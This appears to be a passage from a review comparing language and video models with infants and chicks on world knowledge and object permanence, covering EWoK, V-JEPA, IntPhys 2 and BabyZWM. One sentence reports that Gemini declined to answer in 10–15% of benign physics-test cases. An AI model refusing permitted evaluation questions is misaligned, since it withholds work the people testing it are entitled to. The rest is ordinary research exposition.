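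Small differences in EWoK scores mean little. Three runs by Brasoveanu and colleagues differed only in their random starting point and scored 56.7, 55.2 and 55.4. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as secondary, partly because its scores appear noisier.

More text improves grammar more reliably than world knowledge. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) reports results for two network designs, each at three training settings, on 10 million and 100 million words. With the larger amount, the average score across the six combinations rose from 65.3 to 73.4 on BLiMP, which tests grammar, and from 51.2 to 53.7 on EWoK, which tests world knowledge.

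The relational models also have an extra inductive bias. Ordinary attention selects earlier words and passes on their features, whereas some of the attention units in these models pass on how two words relate. Part of the inspiration was a finding that seven-month-old infants who learn a pattern such as ABA recognise it in new syllables. Among models trained on 10 million words, the best one with relational units scored 70.7 on BLiMP, against 68.2 for the best standard transformer. No such comparison shows that relational units produced the EWoK record. The model that set it is three times the size of the baseline and used a different training recipe. In the 10-million-word tests, giving relational units a larger share of the network slightly lowered EWoK scores.

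### Which facts large models know

Large models, which typically train on trillions of words, do much better on EWoK. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 of them, all from 2024 or earlier, and the best, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80%. The table gives percentage scores for the average of the 20 models, the best model in each domain and the human raters.

| Domain | A fact of the kind it tests | Average | Best | Humans |
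|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being rude to someone is insulting them | 85.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Social properties | A dependable person is trustworthy | 83.9 | 90.5 | 99.7 |
| Material dynamics | Fabric folds and liquid pours | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| Social relations | Whoever pays the salary is the boss | 76.1 | 85.6 | 99.2 |
| Quantitative properties | Someone who needs more does not have enough | 72.5 | 82.3 | 98.6 |
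| Physical dynamics | A ball that rotates is rolling, not sliding | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| Agent properties | Liking one thing less means preferring the other | 68.3 | 77.8 | 97.5 |
| Physical interactions | A dropped object moves towards the ground | 67.2 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
| Material properties | A thing one can see through is transparent | 66.9 | 75.5 | 92.1 |
| Physical relations | The object that takes up more space is bigger | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
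| Spatial relations | If A is left of B, then B is right of A | 61.5 | 74.9 | 95.8 |

Models mostly scored highest on social knowledge and lowest on spatial knowledge, and the order was much the same across models. People found spatial relations easy, so those items are not harder for everyone. Current models are far stronger and would probably score higher.

This ranking by difficulty, however, does not show which kind of knowledge a model acquires first. To find that out, researchers would have to score the same model by domain at several points in its training. BabyLM's leaderboard gives each model only one overall EWoK score, so it is unclear whether the few points above chance come mainly from social items.

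The ranking also doesn't divide neatly into social and physical domains. Material dynamics is physical knowledge, and it became the easiest domain once Ivanova and colleagues allowed for sentence length, word frequency and the design of the items. One possible reason is that "pour" and "liquid" often occur together in text, whereas common word pairings don't show which side of Ali the piano is on. Consistent with this, a crude program that added up the meanings of the words and ignored their order helped to predict where the models did well, but not where people did.

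The kind of text may matter as well as the amount. Phi-1.5, one of the smallest models tested, scored the 92% in physical dynamics, which is above the human score. Its developers trained it largely on text generated by another language model, and Ivanova and colleagues suggest this may explain its unusual results. If so, a modest amount of suitable text can teach some physical facts, though the model that generated the text presumably needed far more.

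### Adding pictures and conversation

Pictures might help where text alone teaches little about the world. BabyLM had a separate track for models trained on text and images, but Choshen and colleagues report that no entry ever beat the organisers' baselines. The only model entered in 2025 averaged 49.0 on the language tests, against 55.8 for the better image-trained baseline and 63.0 for the best text-only baseline. The organisers closed the track in 2026 and now allow images in the main tracks.

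This is weak evidence against learning from sight. The training text was still limited to 100 million words, so image captions replaced half the ordinary text in the supplied collection. Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that the ready-made image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

Conversation has not closed the gap either. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models trained on dialogue and then rewarded for good replies scored near chance on EWoK. The organisers' baseline for the same track, which learned from a larger model's corrections, also scored near chance on EWoK, though it reached 72.2 on BLiMP.

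Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, tried a lighter use of pictures. The name refers to St Augustine's recollection that he learned words when his elders pointed at things and named them. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which normally starts out random. Bylinina instead used pictures to set the starting embeddings of words that label something in them. For "banana", a vision network turned each labelled banana in four picture collections into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists became the word's first embedding. The model then trained on about 10 million words of text alone.

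Bylinina built nine such models, combining three vision networks with three vocabulary sizes. All nine improved on COMPS, a test of which properties things have, by 1.3 points on average. Scores on BLiMP and EWoK showed no consistent change. Within EWoK, scores on quantitative properties rose by 3.1 points, while those on spatial relations fell by 1.0 and those on physical interactions hardly changed. The pictures seem to have helped with the properties of things, but not with spatial relations or physical interactions.

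A purpose-built test, with pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", showed an advantage of two to three points in three repeated runs. Even there the cause is uncertain, because words that appear in pictures also tend to be common. When Bylinina compared items of similar frequency, those with picture-based words gained hardly more than the others.

The experiment also relates to the nativist question. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued, against Augustine, that pointing can teach a word only to someone who already divides the scene into objects and properties. Core knowledge would give an infant that ability. Bylinina's model did not need this ability because the picture collections came with a labelled box around each object.

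### Is grammar easier to learn, or easier to test?

The simplest reading of these results is that a model can learn the form of language from relatively little text but needs far more to learn facts about the world. In support of this, some models trained on 100 million words match a 70-billion-weight Llama on BLiMP, but the best of them is 18 points behind Llama-3-70B on EWoK. Llama is also a much larger network and can store more facts, but size probably does not explain the whole gap, since the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 scored only three points below the large one. *Probing Across Time* (2021), which followed the language model RoBERTa through its training, likewise found that the model learned syntax early and that commonsense knowledge suffered when training data were scarce.

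The other possibility is that EWoK is a harder kind of test. A BLiMP sentence contains everything needed to judge it, while EWoK requires a model to use one sentence to judge the next. A small model might have learned that dropped things fall and still fail to use the context. Results on Entity Tracking, where a model must work out what is in a box after a series of moves, suggest that small models do struggle with this. In the 2025 version each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%. The 2026 model with the best EWoK score got 20.9%.

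COMPS helps separate the two explanations because, like BLiMP, it compares whole sentences. The 100-million-word models in the table scored between 56 and 59 on COMPS, close to their EWoK scores and about 20 points below their BLiMP scores. EWoK's format therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But COMPS has its own difficulties, such as invented words and distracting sentences, so the size of the gap in knowledge remains uncertain.

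A score of 80 is impressive, but it doesn't settle Chomsky's argument about grammar, because an average over many rules may hide one that the models never learn. The low EWoK scores suggest that the words a child hears would not be enough by themselves to teach knowledge of the world, at least to learners like these. They are not evidence that children are born with that knowledge, because a child has also spent months watching things fall before understanding the word "drop".

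## Object permanence: video models given tests designed for infants

Five-month-olds have already watched many things disappear and come back, so the drawbridge study can't show whether they needed that experience to understand object permanence. Chicks allow a stricter test, because researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. A newly hatched chick can walk, and it imprints on a conspicuous object and tries to stay close to it. When the object goes out of sight, where the chick waits indicates where it expects the object to be.

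### Chicks raised in an impossible world

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one alone in a chamber with monitors on two opposite walls. The chamber held no solid objects, and the chicks ate loose grain from transparent troughs because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. For four days, the eight chicks in the first experiment saw one red object moving around an otherwise empty virtual room, so they never saw one thing hide another.

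In the tests that followed, two virtual screens rose from the floor on either side of the object each time a chick approached it. Either the object moved behind one of the screens, or one screen slid over to cover the object and slid back with the object behind it. The object stayed out of sight for two minutes. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object when the object had moved, and seven did so when the screen had moved. In the second minute the preference was weak.

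The second experiment placed eight other chicks in a room where an object repeatedly moved behind a screen. For four of them, it always reappeared from behind the same screen. For the other four, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. Each chick saw thousands of these events, and the impossible world was just as predictable as the natural one. During the tests the screens stayed up, so the trials gave the chicks no further evidence. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen the object had gone behind, including the four that had never seen it reappear from there.

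This is strong evidence for an innate contribution. A learner that fitted its expectations to what it had seen would have waited at the opposite screen. Four chicks per world is a small sample, but the chicks averaged more than 1,600 test trials each, so luck is unlikely to explain any one bird's preference. The kind of test may matter more. The review *Thinking chickens* describes earlier experiments in which chicks had difficulty predicting where a ball they had imprinted on would come to rest, and others in which they chose the correct screen.

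Experience still affects whether chicks develop object permanence. Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, found that chicks did not develop it when reared with objects that jumped from place to place in plain view. In the 2024 study, the object teleported only while hidden and moved smoothly whenever the chicks could see it. Chicks may need to see smooth motion before they expect hidden objects to persist.

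The chicks may also not have represented a hidden object at all. *woods new preprint on object permanence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a fixed circuit in the brainstem might keep a map of places worth approaching and shift it along with any motion the chick sees. Such a map would lead the chick to the correct screen in all of these tests, even when the screen carried the object away. Because the circuit doesn't learn, thousands of counterexamples would not change it. It would be innate and useful only in a world where objects persist, but it would not be a belief about objects.

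Wood and colleagues suggest that the chicks may have learned object permanence before they hatched. Long before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. One of the brain's learning rules strengthens links between signals that come close together in time. Together, the waves and this rule could prepare a brain to expect objects to persist before it sees anything. If that part of the brain then stopped changing, later evidence would not change that expectation.

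*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) tested part of this idea by training small transformers on simulated retinal waves. The networks developed three features of a newborn's visual system: early layers that respond to edges, later layers that respond to shapes, and units that cover a steadily larger area of the image from layer to layer. The experiment did not test object permanence. Learning networks also do not always match chicks. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) put learning algorithms into artificial chicks, and none of them could recognise an object against new backgrounds, which every real chick did.

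Justin Wood, who led the 2024 chick study, now leans towards empiricism. In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Wood argues that core skills emerge as a general-purpose learner adapts to its experience before and after birth. On Dupre's definition of "innate", though, whatever a chick learns from retinal waves still counts as innate, because the waves come from its own eyes rather than from interaction with the environment. Nativists and empiricists can therefore both accept that the chick acquires the bias through Wood's mechanism before it sees its first object.

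### Surprise as prediction error

V-JEPA, a video model from the company Meta, starts with random weights and learns by filling in missing parts of videos. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave it tests based on violation of expectation, the infant method described earlier. The model trains in four steps:

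1. Software cuts a three-second clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and hides large regions of the picture for the whole clip.
2. A network called the *encoder* turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, their *features*.
3. A second network, the *predictor*, estimates the features of the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder works out the actual features of the hidden blocks, and training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

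In symbols:

loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − copy(hidden part) |

The bars stand for the total size of the differences between the two lists. A model that predicts pixels has to predict every leaf of a windblown tree correctly. V-JEPA can leave unpredictable details out of its features and keep, for instance, the presence of the tree. It could also bring the loss to zero by giving every clip identical features, which the slow copy helps to prevent.

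After training, the same calculation gives a measure of surprise. The model receives the first frames of a short stretch of video and predicts the features of the frames that follow:

surprise = | predictor(encoder(frames so far)) − copy(frames that follow) |

The researchers repeated this throughout each clip and averaged the results. They never trained the model to tell possible events from impossible ones.

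A surprise score for a single clip is hard to interpret because some scenes are harder to predict than others whatever happens in them, so the clips come in matched pairs. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen in both clips, and when the screen drops, the ball is there in one clip and missing in the other. The model passes if its average surprise is higher for the clip with the missing ball, and guessing would pass 50% of pairs. The differences in surprise are small. In one set of object permanence clips, average surprise was about 0.56, and the impossible event raised it by only 0.008.

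### Results on simple scenes

Garrido and colleagues used three tests. IntPhys and GRASP contain simple computer-generated scenes, and InfLevel contains films of real objects. The full-size model picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

For the results by concept, they trained a smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. An untrained network can score above 50% when paired clips differ in some accidental way, as some in GRASP do. The table gives average percentages wherever the trained model was reliably better than the untrained networks.

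| Concept | Test | V-JEPA, smaller version | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Continuity of motion | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuity of motion | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |
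| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Training did not reliably improve V-JEPA's results on constant colour, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. V-JEPA failed these two InfLevel tests because it takes in only three or four seconds of video at a time, and the test clips make sense only to a viewer who remembers an earlier clip, which shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. The failure on solidity in GRASP is more informative, because the infants in the drawbridge study seemed to expect both persistence and solidity, while V-JEPA did well only on persistence. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects seldom interact in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

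On a larger, private set of IntPhys clips, the full-size model chose the wrong clip in fewer than 1% of pairs for each of the three concepts, while people recruited online for an earlier study chose wrongly in 12.5% to 30%. The gap was much smaller when clips were judged one at a time, with error rates of 19% to 30% for the model and 24% to 38% for people.

Three other models did little better than untrained networks. VideoMAEv2 is a similar network that learned to fill in missing pixels. The other two, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are multimodal language models from 2024, and the researchers asked them in words which of two clips broke the laws of physics. These comparisons are loose because VideoMAEv2 had learned from different videos, and Gemini declined to choose in 10% to 15% of cases, which counted as errors.

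V-JEPA also needed surprisingly little video. One of its training collections contains about 15 years of online tutorials on subjects such as cooking. A smaller model trained on a random 128 hours of it scored above 70% on every concept in IntPhys. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day sees that much in two weeks. But the model went through its 128 hours about 2,000 times, because the researchers kept the total amount of training the same, equivalent to 30 years of video. The kind of video mattered too, since a model trained only on short clips of single actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance. Tutorials are also unlike a baby's surroundings, so the next section covers models trained on video from children's head cameras.

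Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. Their results support this for objects that disappear briefly in simple scenes.

### IntPhys 2

Members of the same group then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 clips have realistic lighting and textures, longer disappearances and, in many scenes, a moving camera. Like IntPhys, it groups its clips in fours. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In two clips a brick is in the way, so the ball should bounce off, and rolling straight on is impossible. In the other two there is no brick, so it should roll straight on, and a sudden change of course is impossible. Because each path is possible in one pair and impossible in the other, a model that merely finds one path easier to predict gets one pair right and the other wrong.

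The table gives percentages of correct answers. Guessing yields 50%.

| Viewer | What it learned to predict | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed frames | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mainly text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
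| GPT-4o | Mainly text | not given | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

For the main set, Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result across settings, so even these low scores overstate the models' typical performance. The human scores are based on majority votes among three viewers. All the scores date from mid-2025, and the language models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the rows for language models are weak evidence of what such models can do now.

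In 2026, researchers returned to the test for video models using *probes*. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal features, which shows whether the features contain that information. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that a probe of V-JEPA 2 could separate possible from impossible clips with 57.9% accuracy in scenes the probe had not trained on. The same method identified changes in colour or brightness 97.7% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), which used its own probes, reports accuracies between about 55% and 68% for every network it examined, including three video generators.

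### Why success did not carry over

Realistic scenery does not seem to be the main reason the models do poorly. V-JEPA 2 scored 54% on the easy scenes, which have plain surroundings and brightly coloured shapes, and 59.4% on the hard ones. Models also stayed close to chance when the camera was fixed. These subsets are small, so the differences among them may be noise, but if realistic scenery were the main problem, the easy scenes should have been much easier.

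Bordes and colleagues suggest that memory is the problem, since their clips hide objects for longer than earlier tests did. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) supports this explanation by directly measuring whether V-JEPA 2's predictions still included an object that had just gone out of sight. In one version of the model, the estimated probability that the object was present fell from 0.92 at the first step after it disappeared to 0.00 at the second, about a quarter of a second later. By comparison, the chicks kept going to the correct screen for at least a minute.

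However, the same model's encoder still represented the object as present, and a probe could identify what was inside a closed box for the three and a half seconds after it closed. The predictor did not use this information. Since surprise depends on the predictor, a test of surprise would not detect this knowledge, much as Piaget's search task may not have detected what infants knew.

Video generators have similar trouble. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten of them on scenes where an object leaves the view and comes back, and none reliably preserved the object. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to train the ability directly. They built 150 generators of simulated scenes about permanence and solidity, produced 1.5 million training examples, and trained a model that outperformed others of its type on their own test. Luo and colleagues proposed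 a similar remedy, which raises the same question of whether the skill extends to scenes unlike the training examples.

The measure of surprise may also be at fault. Hristov and colleagues rendered videos of a ball dropping towards a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping at platform height or continuing to fall. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher for stopping in both cases. That is correct over the gap, since a ball can't stop in midair, but wrong over the platform, where the impossible event is falling through. Anyone who tested the model only with the gap would have concluded that it understood support. IntPhys guards against this mistake by grouping its clips in fours, but the 98.1% for support in GRASP would need the same check.

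Other changes unrelated to physics also affected the error. In a different set of videos, a constant shift in colour lowered it, and replacing a clip with a single repeated frame usually raised it. When Hristov and colleagues used a single cut-off to separate possible from impossible clips of the falling ball, about 69% of the possible clips were wrongly flagged as impossible. An increase of 0.008 can be meaningful when two clips are otherwise identical, but other differences between clips can easily hide it.

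### A general objective or a helpful bias?

V-JEPA's success on IntPhys fits two explanations. One is that almost any capable network that predicts video can learn object permanence. The other is that V-JEPA succeeds because its designers had it predict abstract features, which steers it towards whatever stays predictable, such as lasting objects. Garrido and colleagues favour the second as an account of what matters in the design. They found that changing which parts of the video were hidden made little difference, but that the pixel-predicting model failed.

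Later results weaken the contrast with pixel prediction. Cosmos-4B, which Bordes and colleagues class with the pixel predictors, predicts frames in a compressed code designed for rebuilding the picture. It scored 85.4% on IntPhys, almost as high as V-JEPA 2. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of several networks. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy on IntPhys rose sharply about a third of the way through the network, from near chance to between 85% and 95%. The largest version of VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise, though smaller versions did not do so reliably. A network trained to predict pixels can therefore learn to distinguish possible from impossible clips, even if its prediction error hardly shows it. Predicting features probably makes this knowledge easier to acquire and detect, but it does not seem to be necessary.

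Even if it were necessary, that would not make V-JEPA a nativist model. Its objective does not refer to objects and could be used in any domain where some things are more predictable than others. By Margolis and Laurence's criterion, such a mechanism belongs in an empiricist's starting state. Wood and colleagues propose a similar learning rule for the chick's brain, one that favours signals that continue over time.

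Garrido and colleagues varied the amount and type of video used to train V-JEPA, but all of it came from the ordinary world, where hidden objects stay put. A test closer to the chick experiment would train V-JEPA on videos in which every hidden object reappears somewhere else. If the model came to predict the teleporting, its object permanence would be a summary of its data, unlike the chicks'. If it still predicted that objects stay where they were, its design would be contributing more than Garrido and colleagues' results can show.

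## BabyZWM: a model trained on video from children's head cameras

BabyZWM is a video model that researchers at Stanford University trained only on recordings from cameras worn by young children. V-JEPA had learned from online tutorials, which infants don't watch, so its success didn't show whether what a child sees is enough to learn from. BabyZWM tests this for motion, depth, objects and simple physical events such as pushes and falls.

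### Earlier models trained on children's recordings

Head-camera video is difficult to train on because the picture swings and blurs when the child turns, objects block each other from view, and the same few rooms appear day after day. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used about 500 hours of it from three children. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained video models on one child's recordings from ages 6 to 31 months. Both projects used *self-supervised* learning, in which a network learns from raw data without labels. The 2024 models could learn new categories of action from a few labelled examples. Orhan and colleagues took this as a sign that generic learning without strong inductive biases may be enough for part of what children understand about events.

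Such models still did much worse on children's video than on curated images. *The BabyView dataset* (2024), which introduced the collection later used for BabyZWM, reported the same gap and found it especially large in vision.

Early results on words were more encouraging. In the 2024 study by Vong and colleagues described earlier, a network learned to match words to pictures from one child's recordings. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* reports Vong as saying that nothing built into the network gave it clues about language. But the network struggled with "hand", a word infants usually learn early. The journalist Elizabeth Gibney reported Vong's explanation that babies have hands of their own and a lot of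 experience with them.

A second problem with vision models was that they usually needed labelled examples of a kind infants don't get. The models turned a picture into a list of features. To get anything else from them, such as an object's outline, researchers usually trained an extra component on pictures that people had labelled.

### Predicting one frame from another

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, tried to solve both problems with a design they call the Zero-shot World Model, or ZWM. "Zero-shot" means that the model performs a task without having trained on examples of it. BabyZWM is the version that learned from children's video. Training works as follows:

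1. Software takes two frames of a video, 0.15 to 0.45 seconds apart, and divides each into 1,024 square patches.
2. A transformer receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second.
3. The transformer predicts the second frame, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error on the hidden patches.

loss = average of (predicted pixel − actual pixel)²

Suppose the two frames show a red cup sliding across a table. The first frame shows what the cup and table look like, but not how far the cup or the camera will move. A few scattered patches of the second frame show that movement. If one patch shows part of the cup's rim ten pixels to the left of where it was, the rest of the cup has probably moved ten pixels left too. The network can do well only by taking appearance from the first frame and motion from the patches.

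Aw and colleagues checked how much those patches contribute by measuring the error on other patches that always stayed hidden. Revealing 10 of the 1,024 patches reduced the error by 65%, and revealing 10% of them reduced it by about 90%.

### How a predictor can outline an object

The trained network produces pictures, so Aw and colleagues needed a way to get answers about objects or depth from it. They *perturb* the input by changing something small, *compare* the predictions with and without the change, and *aggregate* the differences into an answer. They call each such procedure a *readout*. The comparison is:

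effect = predictor(changed input) − predictor(original input)

The simplest readout measures *optical flow*, the distance and direction each point in a picture moves between two frames. The researchers add a small white dot at a point in the first frame, run the predictor with and without it, and take the place where the two predictions differ most as the point's new position. To measure depth, they apply the same procedure to two pictures taken at the same instant by cameras side by side, because nearby things shift more between the two views than distant ones do.

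Outlining an object combines these steps. Take a photograph of a mug beside a book:

1. The photograph serves as the first frame. The second frame is hidden, except that the researchers put a patch of the mug 30 pixels to the right of its real position and leave the corners of the picture where they were.
2. The predictor fills in the rest. If it has learned that a mug moves in one piece, it draws the whole mug 30 pixels to the right and the book in its old place.
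3. The white-dot method measures how far each point moved between the photograph and the prediction. Points on the mug moved about 30 pixels, and points on the book hardly moved.
4. A program keeps the points that moved more than a set amount. The researchers repeat this for eight directions and combine the results into one outline.

The corners show the network that the camera is still. Without them, it could treat the displaced patch as a sign that the child's head had turned, and shift the whole scene.

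The physics test uses pairs of pictures of a hand and one or two objects on a table, before and after the hand moves. The network receives the first picture, a patch showing where the hand ended up and some unchanged patches from the border. It then predicts the second picture, and passes if its prediction is closer to the real second picture than to the first. The 100 pairs cover five kinds of event:

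- An object moves as a whole when the hand moves part of it.
- An object falls when its support goes.
- An object that carries another takes it along.
- A pushed object pushes the next one.
- Moving one object leaves a separate one where it was.

### Results from 34 children, and from one

The BabyView collection contains 868 hours of video from 34 children. Most of it comes from children between about five months and three years old, and about 100 hours come from older children at a preschool. At ten waking hours a day, that is about three months of experience. Training used about 102 million pairs of frames, or slightly more than one pair for each frame in the collection. V-JEPA's training, by contrast, repeated its 128 hours of tutorials many times.

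In the table, the flow score measures how accurately a model locates points in the second frame. The depth score is how often the model identifies the farther of two points, and guessing would score 50%. The outline score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover together. A predicted outline of the right size with two thirds of its area on the object would score 50%.

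| Model | Training material | Flow | Depth | Outlines | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyZWM, 1 billion weights | Children's video | 65.0 | 89.3 | 50.0 | 95 |
| BabyZWM, 170 million weights | Children's video | 61.6 | 94.2 | 49.6 | 94 |
| ZWM, 1 billion weights | 7,000 hours of varied video | 74.0 | 96.1 | 61.0 | 100 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Children's video | 21.5 | 68.0 | 37.3 | 37 |
| DINOv3, an image model | Children's video | 34.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 | not tested |
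| Best specialised model | Labelled examples | 62.5 | 100.0 | 62.2 | none exists |

BabyZWM's most impressive result is on motion. It did about as well as specialised networks trained on labelled examples of flow, at least when every model received only two frames. One specialised tracker scored 74.5 when it could use the whole video.

The depth result is less remarkable than it looks, because BabyZWM judged from two pictures, while the people (who scored 84.5%) and the several specialised systems it beat had a single picture. The one specialised system that also used two pictures made no mistakes.

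BabyZWM matched one version of Mask2Former at outlining objects, even though Mask2Former was trained on pictures in which people had outlined the objects. But DINOv3, an ordinary self-supervised model trained on the same children's video as BabyZWM, scored almost as high, and it scored 51.9 with larger images. BabyZWM's design therefore seems to matter much more for motion than for finding objects.

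On the physics test, the published version of V-JEPA 2 scored 96%, while the version trained on children's video scored only 37%. BabyZWM was meant to close this kind of gap, although V-JEPA 2 predicts features, so its scores are not strictly comparable with BabyZWM's. The test is also lenient, because a prediction passes if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture, even if it is still inaccurate. Aw and colleagues therefore also counted how often the predicted motion of the main object was within 50% of its real motion. The larger BabyZWM's predictions met this standard in 98% of cases for objects moving as a whole and 93% for one object pushing another, but only 83% to 84% for the two kinds of support.

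The researchers then trained the model on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. This version did about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks. They also trained versions on this child's recordings in a single pass, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within five minutes, half an hour or a day. These versions did about as well too. Children have to learn in sequence, but this is hard for networks, which often lose what they learned earlier when trained that way.

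BabyZWM reached most of its eventual ability at depth after about 5% of training, at physics after 9%, at flow after 17% and at outlines after 70%. Depth came before flow even though the depth readout uses flow, presumably because a rough measurement of flow is enough to tell which of two points is farther away. The order should not be read as a timetable for infants, and Aw and colleagues caution that it partly reflects how difficult each test is.

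The researchers also compared the models' internal features with recordings from human and macaque visual cortex, but the scores hardly differed between models. On a scale where 1 is about the best that noise in the recordings allows, the smaller BabyZWM scored 0.97 for the higher visual areas. V-JEPA 2 trained on children's video scored 0.96, even though it failed the physics test.

### The masking and the readout both matter

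BabyZWM's success could come from what the network learned or from the readout, the method the researchers used to get answers from it. To separate the two, Aw and colleagues trained versions of the smaller model with different parts of the frames hidden, then applied two readouts to each. One was the perturbing method described above. The other, which they also used for DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, looks for patches with similar features.

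| Hidden in first and second frame | Flow, matching | Flow, perturbing | Outlines, matching | Outlines, perturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 90% (standard) | 52.6 | 61.6 | 41.7 | 49.6 |
| 90% and 90% | 34.4 | 54.2 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| 45% and 45% | 12.7 | 48.2 | 16.3 | 21.3 |

The last version had as many patches to learn from as the standard one, but they were spread evenly over the two frames. With the same perturbing readout, its outline score was less than half the standard model's, so the readout alone can't explain the standard model's score. The readout does contribute, because it raised every score in the table.

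Showing the whole first frame mattered less for outlines than for motion or depth. The version with 90% of both frames hidden scored within two points of the standard model on outlines, but seven points lower on flow and 22 lower on depth.

### What BabyZWM cannot do or has not been tested on

BabyZWM has no object permanence because it works with only two frames, less than half a second apart in training, and has no memory of anything earlier. Aw and colleagues left out tests with hidden objects because they judged that these mainly measure working memory. That is a reasonable way to isolate physical reasoning, but it means that the BabyZWM results provide no evidence about the ability tested in the drawbridge study.

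The main physics test does not cover mass either, since a hand can push a heavy object as well as a light one. In a small extra test of 12 scenes without a hand, the model predicted that a heavy object would push a light one along and that a light object would stop against a heavy one. Aw and colleagues call this test preliminary and did not score it. The model also makes only one prediction, so when several outcomes are possible, it tends to produce a blurred average of them.

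Aw and colleagues made few direct comparisons with children. They used specialised computer-vision systems as stand-ins for human performance, assuming that people would find these tasks easy. The recordings start at about five months of age, and the single child's start at nine months, whereas infants in the looking-time studies were as young as three and a half months. BabyZWM therefore shows what a network can learn from the experience of older babies and toddlers, which may be richer than that of younger infants.

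BabyZWM also has no named concepts such as "cup", and the same recordings have turned out to be a poor source for them. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on BabyView's pictures and speech, then tested how well the models matched words and sentences to pictures. One scored 53.6% and the other 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on a similar amount of material from captioned photographs.

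The reason seems to be that people seldom talk about what is in front of a child's camera at that moment. Lin and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better words matched the image they accompanied than a randomly chosen one. Captioned photographs scored 0.916 and BabyView scored 0.012. When the researchers shuffled more and more of the captions among the photographs, the models' scores fell steadily, reaching chance once every caption had been reassigned.

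This is in tension with the 2024 result from one child, and Lin and colleagues note that it is still unclear how robust and general that kind of learning is. It also helps explain why BabyZWM succeeded on the same recordings. Almost any two neighbouring frames contain information about how things move, whereas a parent may say "cup" when the cup is in another room. Lin and colleagues suggest that models may need to use gaze and pointing to work out what a speaker means. A nativist could add that infants come prepared to use such cues, but these experiments don't test that.

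### Are the readouts innate knowledge?

Aw and colleagues describe their model as a form of "architectural nativism", in which the architecture, the learning rule and the readouts are innate, and everything the network represents about the world is learned. They suggest that evolution could have wired the readouts into the brain as "compact programs, not stored knowledge", and that their results challenge nativists who believe in extensive innate content.

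Whether that is right depends largely on how one classifies the readouts. People wrote a separate readout for each task, and training did not change them. The outline readout treats whatever moves together as one object. The depth readout treats things that shift less between two views as farther away. Neither assumption is stated explicitly in the programs, but each readout would give useless answers in a world where its assumption was false. By Margolis and Laurence's criterion, nativism would be partly right if the brain had a built-in program just for finding objects.

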